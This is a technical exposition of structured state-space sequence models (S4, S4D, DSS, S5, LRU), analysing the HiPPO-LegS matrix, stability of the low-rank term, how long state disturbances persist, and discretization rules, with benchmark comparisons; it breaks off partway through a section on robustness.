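The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues and stays the same under a change of coordinates. It therefore gives a simple way to divide the damping between the two parts. In the starting matrix, $\Lambda$ has $N$ entries with real part $-\tfrac12$, and the rank-one term contributes minus the sum of the squares $P_n^2 = n + \tfrac12$:

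$$\underbrace{-\frac{N}{2}}_{\Lambda} \;\underbrace{-\,\frac{N^2}{2}}_{-pp^*} \;=\; -\frac{N(N+1)}{2} \;=\; -(1 + 2 + \dots + N)$$

For $N = 2$, the decay rates add up to 3, of which 1 comes from $\Lambda$ and 2 from the rank-one term. For $N = 64$, they add up to 2,080, of which 32 comes from $\Lambda$ and 2,048, or more than 98%, from the rank-one term.

The rank-one term spreads this damping unevenly. Without it, all 64 decay rates would be ½. With it, they range from 1 to 64, so the longest time constant only halves, from 2 to 1. The average rate of 32.5 is therefore a poor guide to how long a disturbance lasts.

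## The sign of the low-rank term and the decay of disturbances

S4 starts from a Hurwitz matrix, one whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But in *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that S4's state matrices were generally no longer Hurwitz after training. They were building SaShiMi, a network of S4 layers that generates raw audio one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio. The problem had not appeared in models that only classified sequences of fixed length.

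### Why training did not reveal the instability

Goel and colleagues write the state matrix as $\Lambda + pq^*$, with the minus sign of $\Lambda - PQ^*$ absorbed into $q$. Training adjusts $p$ and $q$ separately, and nothing keeps the eigenvalues of the sum in the left half-plane, where disturbances decay.

During training, S4 uses only the convolution kernel, and it learns $\tilde C = C(I - \bar A^L)$ in place of $C$. A mode with eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ therefore contributes to the kernel at lag $j$ in proportion to

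$$\frac{\bar\lambda^{\,j}}{1-\bar\lambda^{L}}$$

If $\bar\lambda = 0.999$ and $L$ is large, this starts near 1 and decays. If $\bar\lambda = 1.001$, it is close to $-\bar\lambda^{\,j-L}$, which starts near zero and grows in magnitude to about 1 at the end of the window. Apart from the sign, the two kernels are almost mirror images. Both are bounded, so an eigenvalue outside the unit circle causes no overflow in training, and the loss contains no penalty for it.

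Generation, by contrast, multiplies the state by $\bar A$ at every sample. SaShiMi's training clips of piano music lasted 8 seconds, or 128,000 samples. Over that length, an assumed eigenvalue of 1.001 would multiply a disturbance by about $10^{55}$. A disturbance of size 1 would exceed the largest single-precision number, $3.4\times10^{38}$, after about 89,000 samples, or 5.5 seconds. A model can therefore train normally and then fail within seconds of generating.

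### The repair

Goel and colleagues replaced $\Lambda + pq^*$ with $\Lambda - pp^*$. Setting $q = -p$ in this way means the low-rank term can only add damping, because $v^*(-pp^*)v = -|p^*v|^2$ is never positive. S4's fast algorithm still works, and the model can still start from HiPPO-LegS, whose decomposition already has the same vector on both sides.

Two other HiPPO matrices, LegT and LagT, also have the tied form. In both, the entries of $\Lambda$ are purely imaginary, so all the damping comes from the low-rank term. In LagT, the simplest case, the eigenvalues all equal $-\tfrac12$, but without the low-rank term every disturbance would keep its size.

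Their Proposition 4.3 states that $A = \Lambda - pp^*$ is Hurwitz if every entry of $\Lambda$ has a negative real part. To prove it, take an eigenvector $v$ of length 1 with eigenvalue $\mu$, and multiply $Av = \mu v$ by $v^*$ from the left:

$$\mu = v^*Av = \sum_j \lambda_j |v_j|^2 - |p^*v|^2$$

The numbers $|v_j|^2$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $\lambda_j$. Taking real parts gives

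$$\operatorname{Re}\mu = \sum_j \operatorname{Re}(\lambda_j)\,|v_j|^2 - |p^*v|^2 \;\le\; \max_j \operatorname{Re}\lambda_j \;<\; 0$$

This also shows that no mode decays more slowly than the slowest entry of $\Lambda$. The published proof is slightly loose because it requires only that $A + A^*$ be negative semidefinite, and a pure rotation satisfies that condition but never decays. If the entries of $\Lambda$ have strictly negative real parts, $A + A^*$ is negative definite and the proof holds.

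### What the models constrained in practice

The proposition lets us constrain only the entries of $\Lambda$ instead of the whole matrix, and this is easy to do. We can store a real number $a_j$ for each entry and set $\operatorname{Re}\lambda_j = -e^{a_j}$, which is negative whatever value $a_j$ takes in training.

Goel and colleagues proposed this but did not use it in their main experiments. They froze $pp^*$, $B$ and the step size at their starting values and trained $\Lambda$ without restriction. The trained models were stable but performed slightly worse than models with the original S4 parameterization. Rerunning everything with the exponential would have taken a lot of compute. Nothing enforced the proposition's condition on $\Lambda$, so the stability of the main SaShiMi models is an empirical finding.

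A smaller experiment compared the parameterizations using two-layer models trained on four hours of piano music. With the HiPPO matrix frozen, the model's error was 1.445 bits per audio sample. Training $\Lambda + pq^*$ reduced the error to 1.420 but made generation unstable. Training $\Lambda - pp^*$ reduced it to 1.419 and generation stayed stable, so the restriction did not measurably increase error on this task.

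SaShiMi's listening tests are weaker evidence on this point than the researchers' comparison of the largest eigenvalue sizes of the trained transition matrices, where the tied form removed the instability. Listeners rated the musicality of SaShiMi's 16-second clips, twice the training length, at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for WaveNet, the best-rated earlier model. But the researchers had first removed noise-like clips from every model's output, and these might well have included clips ruined by instability.

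The exponential soon became standard. Gu and colleagues list it as part of S4 in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, also from 2022. Other designs constrain the discrete model directly. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025), for example, builds the transition matrix from scaled rotations and passes each scale through a tanh function, which keeps it below 1.

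### How fast a disturbance shrinks

The proof considers eigenvectors, but the same calculation works for any disturbance and gives more information than the eigenvalues do. The results below are calculated from the published HiPPO-LegS matrix, not measured on a trained model.

Recall that $A = -\tfrac12 I + S - PP^\top$, with $S$ skew-symmetric and $P_n = \sqrt{n+\tfrac12}$. A disturbance obeys $\delta' = A\delta$, so its squared length changes at the rate

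$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = 2\,\delta^\top A\,\delta = -\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,(P^\top\delta)^2$$

The skew-symmetric part drops out because $\delta^\top S\delta = 0$; it rotates the disturbance without changing its length. Both remaining terms are negative or zero, so the length never grows, and after time $t$ it is at most $e^{-t/2}$ times its original value.

Disturbances never grow under HiPPO-LegS, which is surprising for a matrix whose eigenvectors overlap so badly. In the two-by-two example in the first section, both modes decayed, yet a disturbance still grew to 2.5 times its original size. HiPPO-LegS is also far from normal, but its fastest possible initial growth rate is $-\tfrac12$ for every $N$ above 1, so the overlap only slows the initial decay.

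At any moment, the length shrinks at the rate

$$\frac12 + \frac{(P^\top\delta)^2}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

A disturbance perpendicular to $P$ initially decays at a rate of $\tfrac12$, half that of the slowest mode. A disturbance along $P$ initially decays at $\tfrac12 + \|P\|^2 = \tfrac12 + N^2/2$. With $N = 64$, this is 2,048.5, while the fastest mode decays at 64. A disturbance in a random direction initially decays at 32.5 on average, which is also the average decay rate of the modes. The extreme rates do not last, because $S$ keeps turning the disturbance towards or away from $P$.

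The guarantee carries over to discrete steps. For the zero-order hold this is immediate, since it solves the continuous equation exactly. For the bilinear rule, let $y = (I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A)^{-1}\delta$. Then

$$\|\bar A\delta\|^2 - \|\delta\|^2 = \left\|\left(I+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)y\right\|^2 - \left\|\left(I-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)y\right\|^2 = 2\Delta\, y^\top A\,y < 0$$

Every step therefore shrinks every disturbance, whatever the step size. All of this also holds in S4's diagonal-plus-low-rank coordinates, because the change of coordinates is unitary.

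### The two-dimensional case

For $N = 2$, whose eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-2$, the matrix exponential is short enough to write out:

$$e^{At} = \begin{pmatrix} e^{-t} & 0\\ -\sqrt3\,(e^{-t}-e^{-2t}) & e^{-2t}\end{pmatrix}$$

The unit vector along $P$ is $(0.5,\ 0.866)$, and $(0.866,\ -0.5)$ is perpendicular to it. Applying the matrix to each gives the lengths below. The last two columns show what would remain of any disturbance without the rank-one term, and the estimate from the slowest eigenvalue alone. One step is 0.01 units of time, and at that step size the bilinear rule gives the same figures to three decimals.

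| Time $t$ | Steps | Perpendicular to $P$ | Along $P$ | No rank-one term | $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.951 | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.755 | 0.323 | 0.779 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.524 | 0.202 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

After 100 steps, a disturbance perpendicular to $P$ retains 2.6 times as much of its length as one along $P$. The slowest eigenvalue predicts a retained fraction of 0.368 for both, which is too low for the perpendicular disturbance and too high for the one along $P$. Direction therefore matters a good deal at this range to someone who wants an edit to the state to last.

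It matters less in the long run. The perpendicular disturbance is 1.73 times the unit eigenvector of the slow mode plus one unit of the fast mode, and the two partly cancel at the start. Once the fast mode has decayed, $1.73\,e^{-t}$ remains. The disturbance along $P$ contains one unit of the slow mode and ends up at $e^{-t}$. From then on, the perpendicular disturbance reaches any given size 0.55 units of time, or 55 steps, after the other.

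Deleting the rank-one term has a larger effect over long times. By step 400, more than four times as much of the disturbance remains without the term as in the slower-decaying case that keeps it.

### Erasing along the direction of writing

The input vector $B$ of HiPPO-LegS is exactly $\sqrt2$ times $P$. The direction in which disturbances shrink fastest is thus the direction in which the model writes its inputs. Substituting $PP^\top = \tfrac12 BB^\top$ into the state equation gives

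$$x' = \left(-\tfrac12 I + S\right)x + B\left(u - \tfrac12 B^\top x\right)$$

The low-rank term now appears as half of $B^\top x$ subtracted from the input $u$ before $u$ enters the state along $B$.

The number $B^\top x$ is the state's reconstruction of the input at the present moment. With the warped Legendre polynomials that Gu and colleagues derive in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, the state reconstructs the input of age $s$ as $\sum_n x_n L_n(e^{-s})$. At age zero, $L_n(1) = \sqrt{2n+1} = B_n$, so the sum becomes $B^\top x$. *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (2026) obtains the vector $B$ from the same boundary value. *HiPPO-Prophecy* (2024) also evaluates the reconstruction at the present, but applies it to $x'$ instead of $x$, so its output approximates the input's rate of change.

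Why only half? The factor depends on how one splits the matrix. S4's split leaves a normal matrix behind, which is what its algorithm needs. Another split is easier to interpret:

$$x' = Ux + B\left(u - B^\top x\right), \qquad U_{nk} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n<k\\ n & n=k\\ 0 & n>k\end{cases}$$

Here $U$ only moves the stored history further into the past. Its entries follow from a formula for the derivatives of Legendre polynomials that Gu and colleagues use in their proof. As the stored curve moves back, a gap opens at the present, which the polynomial fills by extrapolation. The correction replaces the extrapolated value $B^\top x$ with the true input $u$. On its own, $U$ would be unstable, with eigenvalues $0, 1, \dots, N-1$, because extrapolated polynomials grow quickly.

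A constant input shows how the two splits relate. If $u = 1$ and the state has settled, then $x = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and $B^\top x = 1$. The full correction is zero because the reconstruction is right. In S4's split, the remaining half-correction is $\tfrac12 B$, and the normal part $(-\tfrac12 I + S)x$ cancels it.

For a disturbance, the inputs of the two runs cancel and only the erasure remains. In terms of $B$, the rate of change of the squared length is

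$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = -\|\delta\|^2 - (B^\top\delta)^2$$

The first term reflects the ageing of the stored history, which loses weight as $e^{-s}$. The second reflects the correction, which erases any error the disturbance causes in the present value. In the example with $N = 2$, the disturbance along $P$ changes the reconstructed history by $3e^{-s} - 1$, which adds 2 to the present value, and the model removes it quickly. The perpendicular disturbance changes the history by $1.73\,(1 - e^{-s})$, which is zero at the present and largest in the distant past, so the correction has nothing to erase at first.

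This protection is temporary. The perpendicular disturbance changes the reconstructed present value by $1.73\,(e^{-2t} - e^{-t})$, which starts at zero, reaches $-0.43$ after 69 steps and then fades. An output computed from this value would show no effect at first and a clear one later, even though the disturbance itself shrinks throughout.

Real inputs also start in the fast direction. A single input pulse adds a multiple of $B$ to the state, and by $t = 1$ its contribution has fallen to 20% of its initial length for $N = 2$ and to about 4% for $N = 64$. Most of the initial length lies in the high-degree coefficients that a sharp pulse requires. These coefficients shrink the most, so the remaining contribution is a smoother record of the pulse.

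A larger state can preserve other disturbances for longer. In the limit of infinite $N$, Gu and colleagues show that the squared length of the state equals the sum of all squared past inputs, each weighted by $e^{-s}$. While the input is zero, every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the length decays as $e^{-t/2}$. For every finite $N$, the slowest eigenvalue is $-1$, so the decay must eventually speed up to $e^{-t}$. With a large state, however, some disturbances first decay at close to $e^{-t/2}$ for a long time, which cannot be predicted from the eigenvalues alone.

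How much of this structure remains after training depends on which parameters are trained. In the main SaShiMi experiments, $p$ and $B$ stayed frozen, so the low-rank term still erased along the write direction, although $B^\top x$ was no longer exactly the reconstructed input once $\Lambda$ had changed. Training $B$ as well can eliminate the alignment entirely. DeltaNet and its successors later built erasure along the write direction into the update rule, with a direction that depends on the current token.

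### What goes wrong when the vectors are untied

None of these guarantees holds for the original S4, because Gu and colleagues made $P$ and $Q$ separate parameters. With $A = \Lambda - PQ^*$, the last term in the proof becomes $-\operatorname{Re}\left[(v^*P)(Q^*v)\right]$, which can be positive or negative. The low-rank term may then amplify a disturbance instead of damping it.

A small change is enough. Start from HiPPO-LegS with $Q = P$, in the original coordinates, and reduce the first entry of $Q$ by an amount $c$. This adds $(c/\sqrt2)\,B$ to the first column of $A$, which was $-B$. The matrix remains lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are still the diagonal entries, and only the first one moves:

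$$-1 \;\longrightarrow\; -1 + \frac{c}{\sqrt2}$$

At $c = \sqrt2$, the first mode stops decaying. For $N = 64$, the vector $Q$ has length 45, so this is a change of about 3%. At $c = 1.5$, the eigenvalue is $+0.061$, and with a step size of 0.01 a disturbance grows about 16,000-fold in one second of audio. This calculation does not show which way training moved $Q$, but it makes it much less surprising that trained matrices generally became unstable.

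Changing the same entry in the other direction causes a subtler problem. For $N = 2$, adding 3 to the first entry of $Q$ moves the eigenvalues from $-1$ and $-2$ to $-3.12$ and $-2$. The slowest mode now decays twice as fast, but the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part rises from $-0.5$ to $+0.20$, so some disturbances now grow before they decay. Checking that a trained matrix is Hurwitz would not detect this growth.

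## Diagonal models: removing the low-rank term

Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, removed the low-rank term a month after Goel and colleagues showed how to keep it from destabilizing the model. The resulting model, DSS, starts from S4's matrix $\Lambda - pp^*$ and keeps only $\Lambda$. Accuracy barely changed, even though this removes more than 98% of the damping from the starting matrix when $N = 64$.

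### DSS

Without the low-rank term, the state entries no longer interact, and the convolution kernel at lag $k$ is a plain sum over modes:

$$C\bar A^k\bar B = \sum_n C_n\,\bar\lambda_n^{\,k}\,\bar B_n$$

Removing the low-rank term makes S4's generating function, Woodbury identity and Cauchy matrix unnecessary. The entries of $\Lambda$ are now the eigenvalues of the state matrix, so decay rates can be read from them.

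Gupta and colleagues ran both models on the Long Range Arena, where DSS averaged 81.9% and S4 averaged 80.2%. Most of DSS's lead comes from the Text task, for which they gave DSS a higher learning rate for the step size than S4. Without Text, DSS averages 81.3% and S4 81.2%. On a ten-word speech recognition task with 16,000 samples per clip, one version of DSS scored 98.2% and S4 scored 98.1%. None of these results has error bars, but a large drop in accuracy would have been visible.

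The starting values of $\Lambda$ still mattered. Drawing their real and imaginary parts at random from a normal distribution lowered accuracy on the Image task from 85.7% to 72.1%, and the model no longer beat chance on Path-X. Cutting the kernel off after 128 steps ruined accuracy on Path-X but lowered it by less than two points on Image, so good accuracy on Image is weak evidence that a model retains information for long.

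DSS has two versions, which treat growing modes differently. One uses the exponential from SaShiMi to force every real part to be negative. The other leaves the real parts unconstrained and divides each mode's kernel by its sum over the training length $L$ to prevent overflow. This normalization gives the kernel the same shape as S4's learned $\tilde C$ did and hides growth in the same way. In the trained models, some real parts had moved from $-\tfrac12$ to positive values.

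To generate step by step with such a mode, Gupta and colleagues rearrange the recurrence into

$$\tilde x_k = \tilde x_{k-1} + e^{-k\lambda\Delta}u_k$$

and rescale $\tilde x_k$ afterwards. A disturbance added to $\tilde x$ never fades, and the rescaling makes its contribution to the actual state grow at every step until the end of the window.

### Why the deletion works for inputs

The S4D paper, in which Gu and colleagues developed DSS into a simpler model, explains its success with Theorem 3. Write $A^{(N)} = A + PP^\top$ for the normal part of the HiPPO-LegS matrix. As $N$ grows, the responses to an input pulse approach each other:

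$$e^{tA^{(N)}}\,\tfrac12 B \;\longrightarrow\; e^{tA}B$$

The form of the state equation in the previous section makes the reason short:

$$x' = A^{(N)}x + B\left(u - \tfrac12 B^\top x\right)$$

With unlimited state entries, the reconstruction $B^\top x$ of the current input is exact, so $B^\top x = u$, and half of the input cancels:

$$x' = A^{(N)}x + \tfrac12 B\,u$$

This is the diagonal model with its input halved, up to a unitary change of coordinates. The low-rank term subtracts half of a quantity that equals the input, so halving $B$ can replace it even though the term has not become small.

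Removing the low-rank term works for this particular matrix, but not for every matrix of this form. S4-FouT, a variant that stores Fourier coefficients of a recent window of the input, also has a diagonal-plus-low-rank matrix. Gu, Karamcheti and Rush show in *Diagonal State Space Models* that without the low-rank term, its responses oscillate forever instead of ending with the window, and the model performs poorly. The low-rank term supplied all the damping, so without it a disturbance would never fade either.

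### What the theorem leaves open for disturbances

The proof needs $B^\top x = u$, which holds for a state built up from inputs. A researcher's edit or a rounding error can put the state anywhere, and the resulting disturbance obeys

$$\delta' = A^{(N)}\delta - \tfrac12 B\,(B^\top\delta) \quad\text{(full)}, \qquad \delta' = A^{(N)}\delta \quad\text{(diagonal)}$$

In the diagonal model, every disturbance shrinks as $e^{-t/2}$, while in the full model the rate at which a disturbance shrinks depends on its direction, as the previous section showed for $N = 2$. The following comparison is calculated from the published matrices for $N = 64$, using exact continuous-time dynamics and a step size of 0.01. Each disturbance adds 1 to one Legendre coefficient.

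| Disturbed coefficient | Left after 100 steps, full | Left after 100 steps, diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| First (degree 0) | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Last (degree 63) | $1.6\times10^{-26}$% | 60.7% |

A constant input of 1 drives both models to exactly the state $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so a disturbance to the first coefficient resembles the effect of an ordinary input history, and it decays at nearly the same speed in both models. A disturbance to the last coefficient alone is an eigenvector of the full matrix with eigenvalue $-64$. Its time constant is 1.6 steps in the full model and 200 in the diagonal one. The ratio between the two is $2N$, so it grows with the size of the state, even though a larger state brings the models' responses to inputs closer together.

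Even an input can reveal the difference between the two models if it is sharp enough. A single pulse adds $B$, which has length 64, to the full model's state and $\tfrac12 B$, which has length 32, to the diagonal model's. By $t = 1$, the full model's response has shrunk to a length of about 2.4, but the diagonal model's still has length 19.4. Most of the excess oscillates rapidly, so a smooth input averages much of it out. It appears as noise in the curves that Gu and colleagues plot for 256 and 1,024 state entries.

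Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the state. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) gives an extreme case. If every transition matrix is invertible, coordinates that change from step to step can turn all of them into the identity without altering the output. In these coordinates, a disturbance stays in the state at full size forever and fades only in the readout. Rochau therefore distinguishes this equivalence from a stricter kind, in which a single fixed basis makes every transition diagonal. S4 meets the stricter condition whenever its trained matrix is diagonalizable, but as with the HiPPO matrix, the basis may be numerically useless.

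### Simpler starting frequencies

S4D is the diagonal model with S4's other conventions, such as separate vectors $B$ and $C$. It can start from the eigenvalues of $A^{(N)}$, an option named S4D-LegS. These all have real part $-\tfrac12$, and Gu and colleagues found by computing them that the largest imaginary part is close to $N^2/\pi$ and that the rest fall off roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. They have no proof of this. It led them to two simpler formulas:

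$$\text{S4D-Inv:}\quad \lambda_n = -\tfrac12 + i\,\frac{N}{\pi}\left(\frac{N}{2n+1} - 1\right), \qquad \text{S4D-Lin:}\quad \lambda_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$$

S4D-Inv approximates S4D-LegS. For $N = 64$, the positive frequencies of S4D-Inv run from 0.3 to 1,283, with most of them at the low end. S4D-Lin uses the evenly spaced frequencies of S4-FouT and adds the damping that S4-FouT's diagonal part lacks.

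At the start of training, all modes in all three versions have the same time constant, two units of continuous time, and differ only in how fast they oscillate. Training can make their time constants differ. In Gupta and colleagues' trained DSS models, the faster-oscillating modes tended to decay faster, and step sizes were generally smaller on the tasks with long dependencies.

### How much the exact eigenvalues matter

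To find out which features of these formulas matter, Gu and colleagues trained small networks with four layers and about 100,000 parameters and averaged the results over several random seeds. They used three datasets:

- sCIFAR, in which the model classifies photographs presented as 1,024 pixels in a row;
- Speech Commands, in which it recognizes one of 35 words from 16,000 audio samples;
- BIDMC, in which it estimates blood oxygen from 4,000 samples of heart and pulse signals.

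The first row of the table gives the accuracy of S4D-Inv in percent, except for BIDMC, where it gives the error and lower is better. The other rows give the change from that baseline.

| Starting eigenvalues | sCIFAR | Speech Commands | BIDMC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Inv | 84.79 | 90.27 | 0.114 |
| Frequencies × 0.01 | −5.03 | −0.08 | +0.028 |
| Frequencies × 100 | −7.77 | −52.31 | +0.034 |
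| Random frequencies, similar distribution | −0.29 | −0.52 | +0.010 |
| Real parts random between −1 and 0 | +0.12 | −2.18 | +0.032 |
| S4D-Inv2: $n+1$ in place of $2n+1$ | −2.62 | −39.84 | +0.005 |
| S4D-Random: random diagonal matrix | −6.32 | −1.95 | +0.034 |
| S4D-Real: $\lambda_n = -(n+1)$ | −5.45 | −10.17 | +0.066 |

The range and distribution of the frequencies matter more than their exact values. Drawing them at random from a similar distribution lowered scores by about half a point, while multiplying them by 100 made the speech model almost useless. That same change lowered S4D-Lin's speech score by only 4 points, but scaling its frequencies in either direction lowered its sCIFAR score by 7 to 8 points.

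Randomizing the real parts changes persistence much more than accuracy. When 32 decay rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the smallest averages $1/33$. A mode with that rate has a time constant of 33 units, compared with 2 units for every mode in S4D-Inv. Accuracy rose slightly on sCIFAR and fell by about two points on speech. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in how long their slowest mode holds a disturbance, at least at the start of training.

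S4D-Real has the same eigenvalues as S4's HiPPO matrix, $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, but it scored 5.45 points lower than S4D-Inv on sCIFAR and 10.17 points lower on speech. The eigenvalues alone therefore cannot explain why S4 works.

The overlap between S4's eigenvectors accounts for the difference between the two matrices. With $y = e^{-t}$, the fourth state entry of S4 responds to a pulse in proportion to

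$$y\left(20y^3 - 30y^2 + 12y - 1\right)$$

S4D-Real supplies only the separate powers of $y$. To reproduce this one response, training would have to find the readout coefficients 20, −30, 12 and −1 and keep them in balance. For the polynomial of degree 63, the largest coefficient is about $10^{46}$, far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to balance. S4's non-normal matrix produces these combinations without the readout having to learn them.

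Calculation also shows that a disturbance can last longer in S4 than in S4D-Real. S4D-Real is diagonal, so at $t = 1$ no disturbance can retain more than $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%, of its length. In S4 with 64 entries, a disturbance to the first coefficient retains 60.5% of its length at the same $t$. An estimate from the eigenvalues would be the same for both models and too low for S4.

### S4 compared with S4D

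With well-chosen eigenvalues, the diagonal models perform close to full S4 but usually slightly worse. The first three columns below are validation results for the small networks, and the last two are test results for larger networks on the Long Range Arena.

| Model | sCIFAR | Speech Commands | BIDMC error | Arena average | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 86.29 | 90.68 | 0.103 | 86.09 | 96.35 |
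| S4D-LegS | 85.64 | 88.47 | 0.115 | 84.89 | 91.95 |
| S4D-Inv | 84.59 | 89.69 | 0.113 | 85.50 | 92.80 |
| S4D-Lin | 85.75 | 89.56 | 0.103 | 78.39 | chance |

S4 learns faster at first, reaching 62% accuracy after one pass through the speech data, compared with 46 to 48% for the diagonal models. When Gu and colleagues froze $A$ and $B$ at their starting values, S4's final lead on speech grew to 8 to 10 points, so training these matrices evidently recovers much of the accuracy lost by removing the low-rank term. In larger networks, the speech results were nearly equal, at 93.6% for S4 and 93.4 to 93.6% for the diagonal models. On Path-X, the longest task, S4 stayed ahead by about four points.

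The low-rank term therefore seems to improve accuracy slightly, but most later designers preferred the simpler code. These benchmarks added to the state only through the inputs, so they could not have shown the difference in how long disturbances last.

### The discretization rule and the fastest mode

Removing the low-rank term also makes the choice of discretization rule much more important for disturbances. S4D can use either the zero-order hold or the bilinear rule. In the small networks, with the exponential keeping the real parts negative, the zero-order hold gave 85.02% on sCIFAR and the bilinear rule 85.20%. Amo Alonso and colleagues list only the exact method, the zero-order hold, in their summary of S4D, so a reader who relies on that summary could assume the wrong rule for a given implementation.

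*Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) points out that the discrete eigenvalues of S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin depend heavily on the step size. The first section gave an example in which the two rules disagree about a fast oscillation. In general, a mode with decay rate $a$ and frequency $\omega$ has these time constants, in steps:

$$\text{zero-order hold:}\;\; \frac{1}{a\Delta}, \qquad \text{bilinear:}\;\; \approx \frac{1}{a\Delta}\left(1 + \frac{\omega^2\Delta^2}{4}\right)$$

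The approximation holds when $a\Delta$ is small. The values below come from applying the rules to the fastest mode of S4D-Inv with $N = 64$, where $a = \tfrac12$ and $\omega \approx 1{,}283$. They are calculated from the published initialization formula, not measured on a trained model.

| Step size $\Delta$ | Zero-order hold | Bilinear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 steps | 2,820 steps |
| 0.01 | 200 steps | 8,440 steps |
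| 0.1 | 20 steps | 82,400 steps |

Under the bilinear rule, a larger step size makes the disturbance last longer here, and this mode's time constant is at least $\omega/a$, about 2,570 steps, at any step size. At $\Delta = 0.1$, four of the 32 positive-frequency modes have bilinear time constants above 1,000 steps.

Full S4 uses the bilinear rule without this problem because its eigenvalues at initialization are real. At the same step size, its fastest mode has almost completely decayed after ten steps. Without the low-rank term, the eigenvalues are those of $\Lambda$, which have large imaginary parts that the bilinear rule discretizes poorly.

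Two models can have nearly the same accuracy even when one of their modes differs in persistence by a factor of about 4,000, because inputs hardly excite that mode. At $\Delta = 0.1$ and with $B_n = 1$, a single input of size 1 adds about 0.0015 to it under either rule, compared with almost 0.1 for the slowest-oscillating mode. A steady input does not build it up, because under the bilinear rule the mode changes sign at almost every step and successive contributions cancel. It would become large only if the input matched that alternation very closely for tens of thousands of steps.

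An injected disturbance bypasses the input factor. Adding 1 to this state entry changes it by about 640 times as much as one unit of input would under the bilinear rule. After 1,000 steps, $2\times10^{-22}$ of the disturbance remains under the zero-order hold and 98.8% under the bilinear rule. With the bilinear rule, 82% would still remain at the end of a one-second speech clip of 16,000 samples. The readout does not suppress this mode, since the entries of $C$ start out random with the same typical size for every mode. The output would therefore carry a rapid alternation that lasts far longer than anything in the model's response to ordinary speech.

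The weak response of fast modes to inputs may be useful. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of DSS without the zero-order-hold input factor $(e^{\lambda\Delta}-1)/\lambda$, which shrinks as the frequency rises. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.2% on Image and to chance on Path-X. Removing the factor also changes the overall scale of the kernel, so the experiment does not isolate the effect on fast modes.

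Gu and colleagues noticed that the bilinear rule smooths S4D-LegS's noisy responses until, at $N = 1{,}024$, they match those of full S4, but left the reason as an open question. The bilinear rule thus brings the two models closest in their response to inputs, but it can also make a disturbance in a fast mode last for tens of thousands of steps.

### S5 and the Linear Recurrent Unit

Two further designs kept the diagonal matrix but changed other parts of the layer. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, which replaces the many separate one-input systems of an S4 layer with a single system that takes in all channels at once. S5 starts from the same eigenvalues as DSS and averaged 87.4% on the Long Range Arena, with 98.5% on Path-X. Smith and colleagues justify the starting matrix by extending Theorem 3 to several inputs,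 but like the original theorem, the extension doesn't cover arbitrary disturbances. Because the channels share one state, a disturbance to a single mode can reach every output of the layer directly, whereas in S4D it reaches only one channel before the layer mixes them.

S5 computes its states with a parallel scan, which combines the steps in a tree instead of one after another. Unlike a convolution, a scan allows a different transition matrix at every step. Smith and colleagues used this property to handle data sampled at irregular times.

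The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) does not use continuous time. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) started from an ordinary recurrent network and changed it piece by piece. Removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence raised accuracy on ListOps from 43.9% to 50.4%. They then made the matrix diagonal and complex, used an exponential to keep its eigenvalues stable, and normalized the activations. The resulting model matched S4, S4D and S5 on the Long Range Arena without HiPPO's formulas. They concluded that the eigenvalues' initial distribution matters, not their specific values, which agrees with the finding that randomizing S4D-Inv's frequencies reduces performance only slightly. Because the LRU learns the eigenvalues of $\bar A$ directly, their absolute values alone give the time constants.

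## Input noise and unreliable eigenvalues after the low-rank term is removed

S4 and its diagonal successors give similar results on ordinary images, text and speech. In *Robustifying State-Space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2024) found inputs on which they differ sharply. To fix this, they replace S4's matrix with a diagonal matrix that has quite different eigenvalues but still gives similar outputs. This raises the question of what S4's eigenvalues tell us about how long disturbances last.

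### Comparing the models frequency by frequency

A linear model turns a steady sine wave into a sine wave of the same frequency, changing only its size and timing. The transfer function gives this change for every frequency $\omega$, measured in radians per unit of continuous time:

$$G(s) = C\,(sI - A)^{-1}B, \qquad s = i\omega$$

The output's amplitude is $|G(i\omega)|$ times the input's. Changing the state's coordinates does not change $G$, so $G$ describes only what the model does to inputs.

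For a diagonal model, $G$ is a sum over modes:

$$G(i\omega) = \sum_n \frac{C_n B_n}{i\omega - \lambda_n}$$

In S4D-LegS every $\lambda_n$ has real part $-\tfrac12$. When the input's frequency matches a mode's, the denominator shrinks to $\tfrac12$ and the mode resonates, which puts a spike in the graph of $|G|$. S4's starting matrix has real eigenvalues, so it has no such resonances and its graph is smooth.

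Lemma 1 of the paper gives the exact difference between the two functions. In the notation used here, and for any shared readout $C$, it amounts to

$$G_{\text{S4D}}(s) = \frac{G_{\text{S4}}(s)}{1+\varphi(s)}, \qquad \varphi(s) = \frac{s}{s+N}\prod_{j=1}^{N-1}\frac{s-j}{s+j}$$

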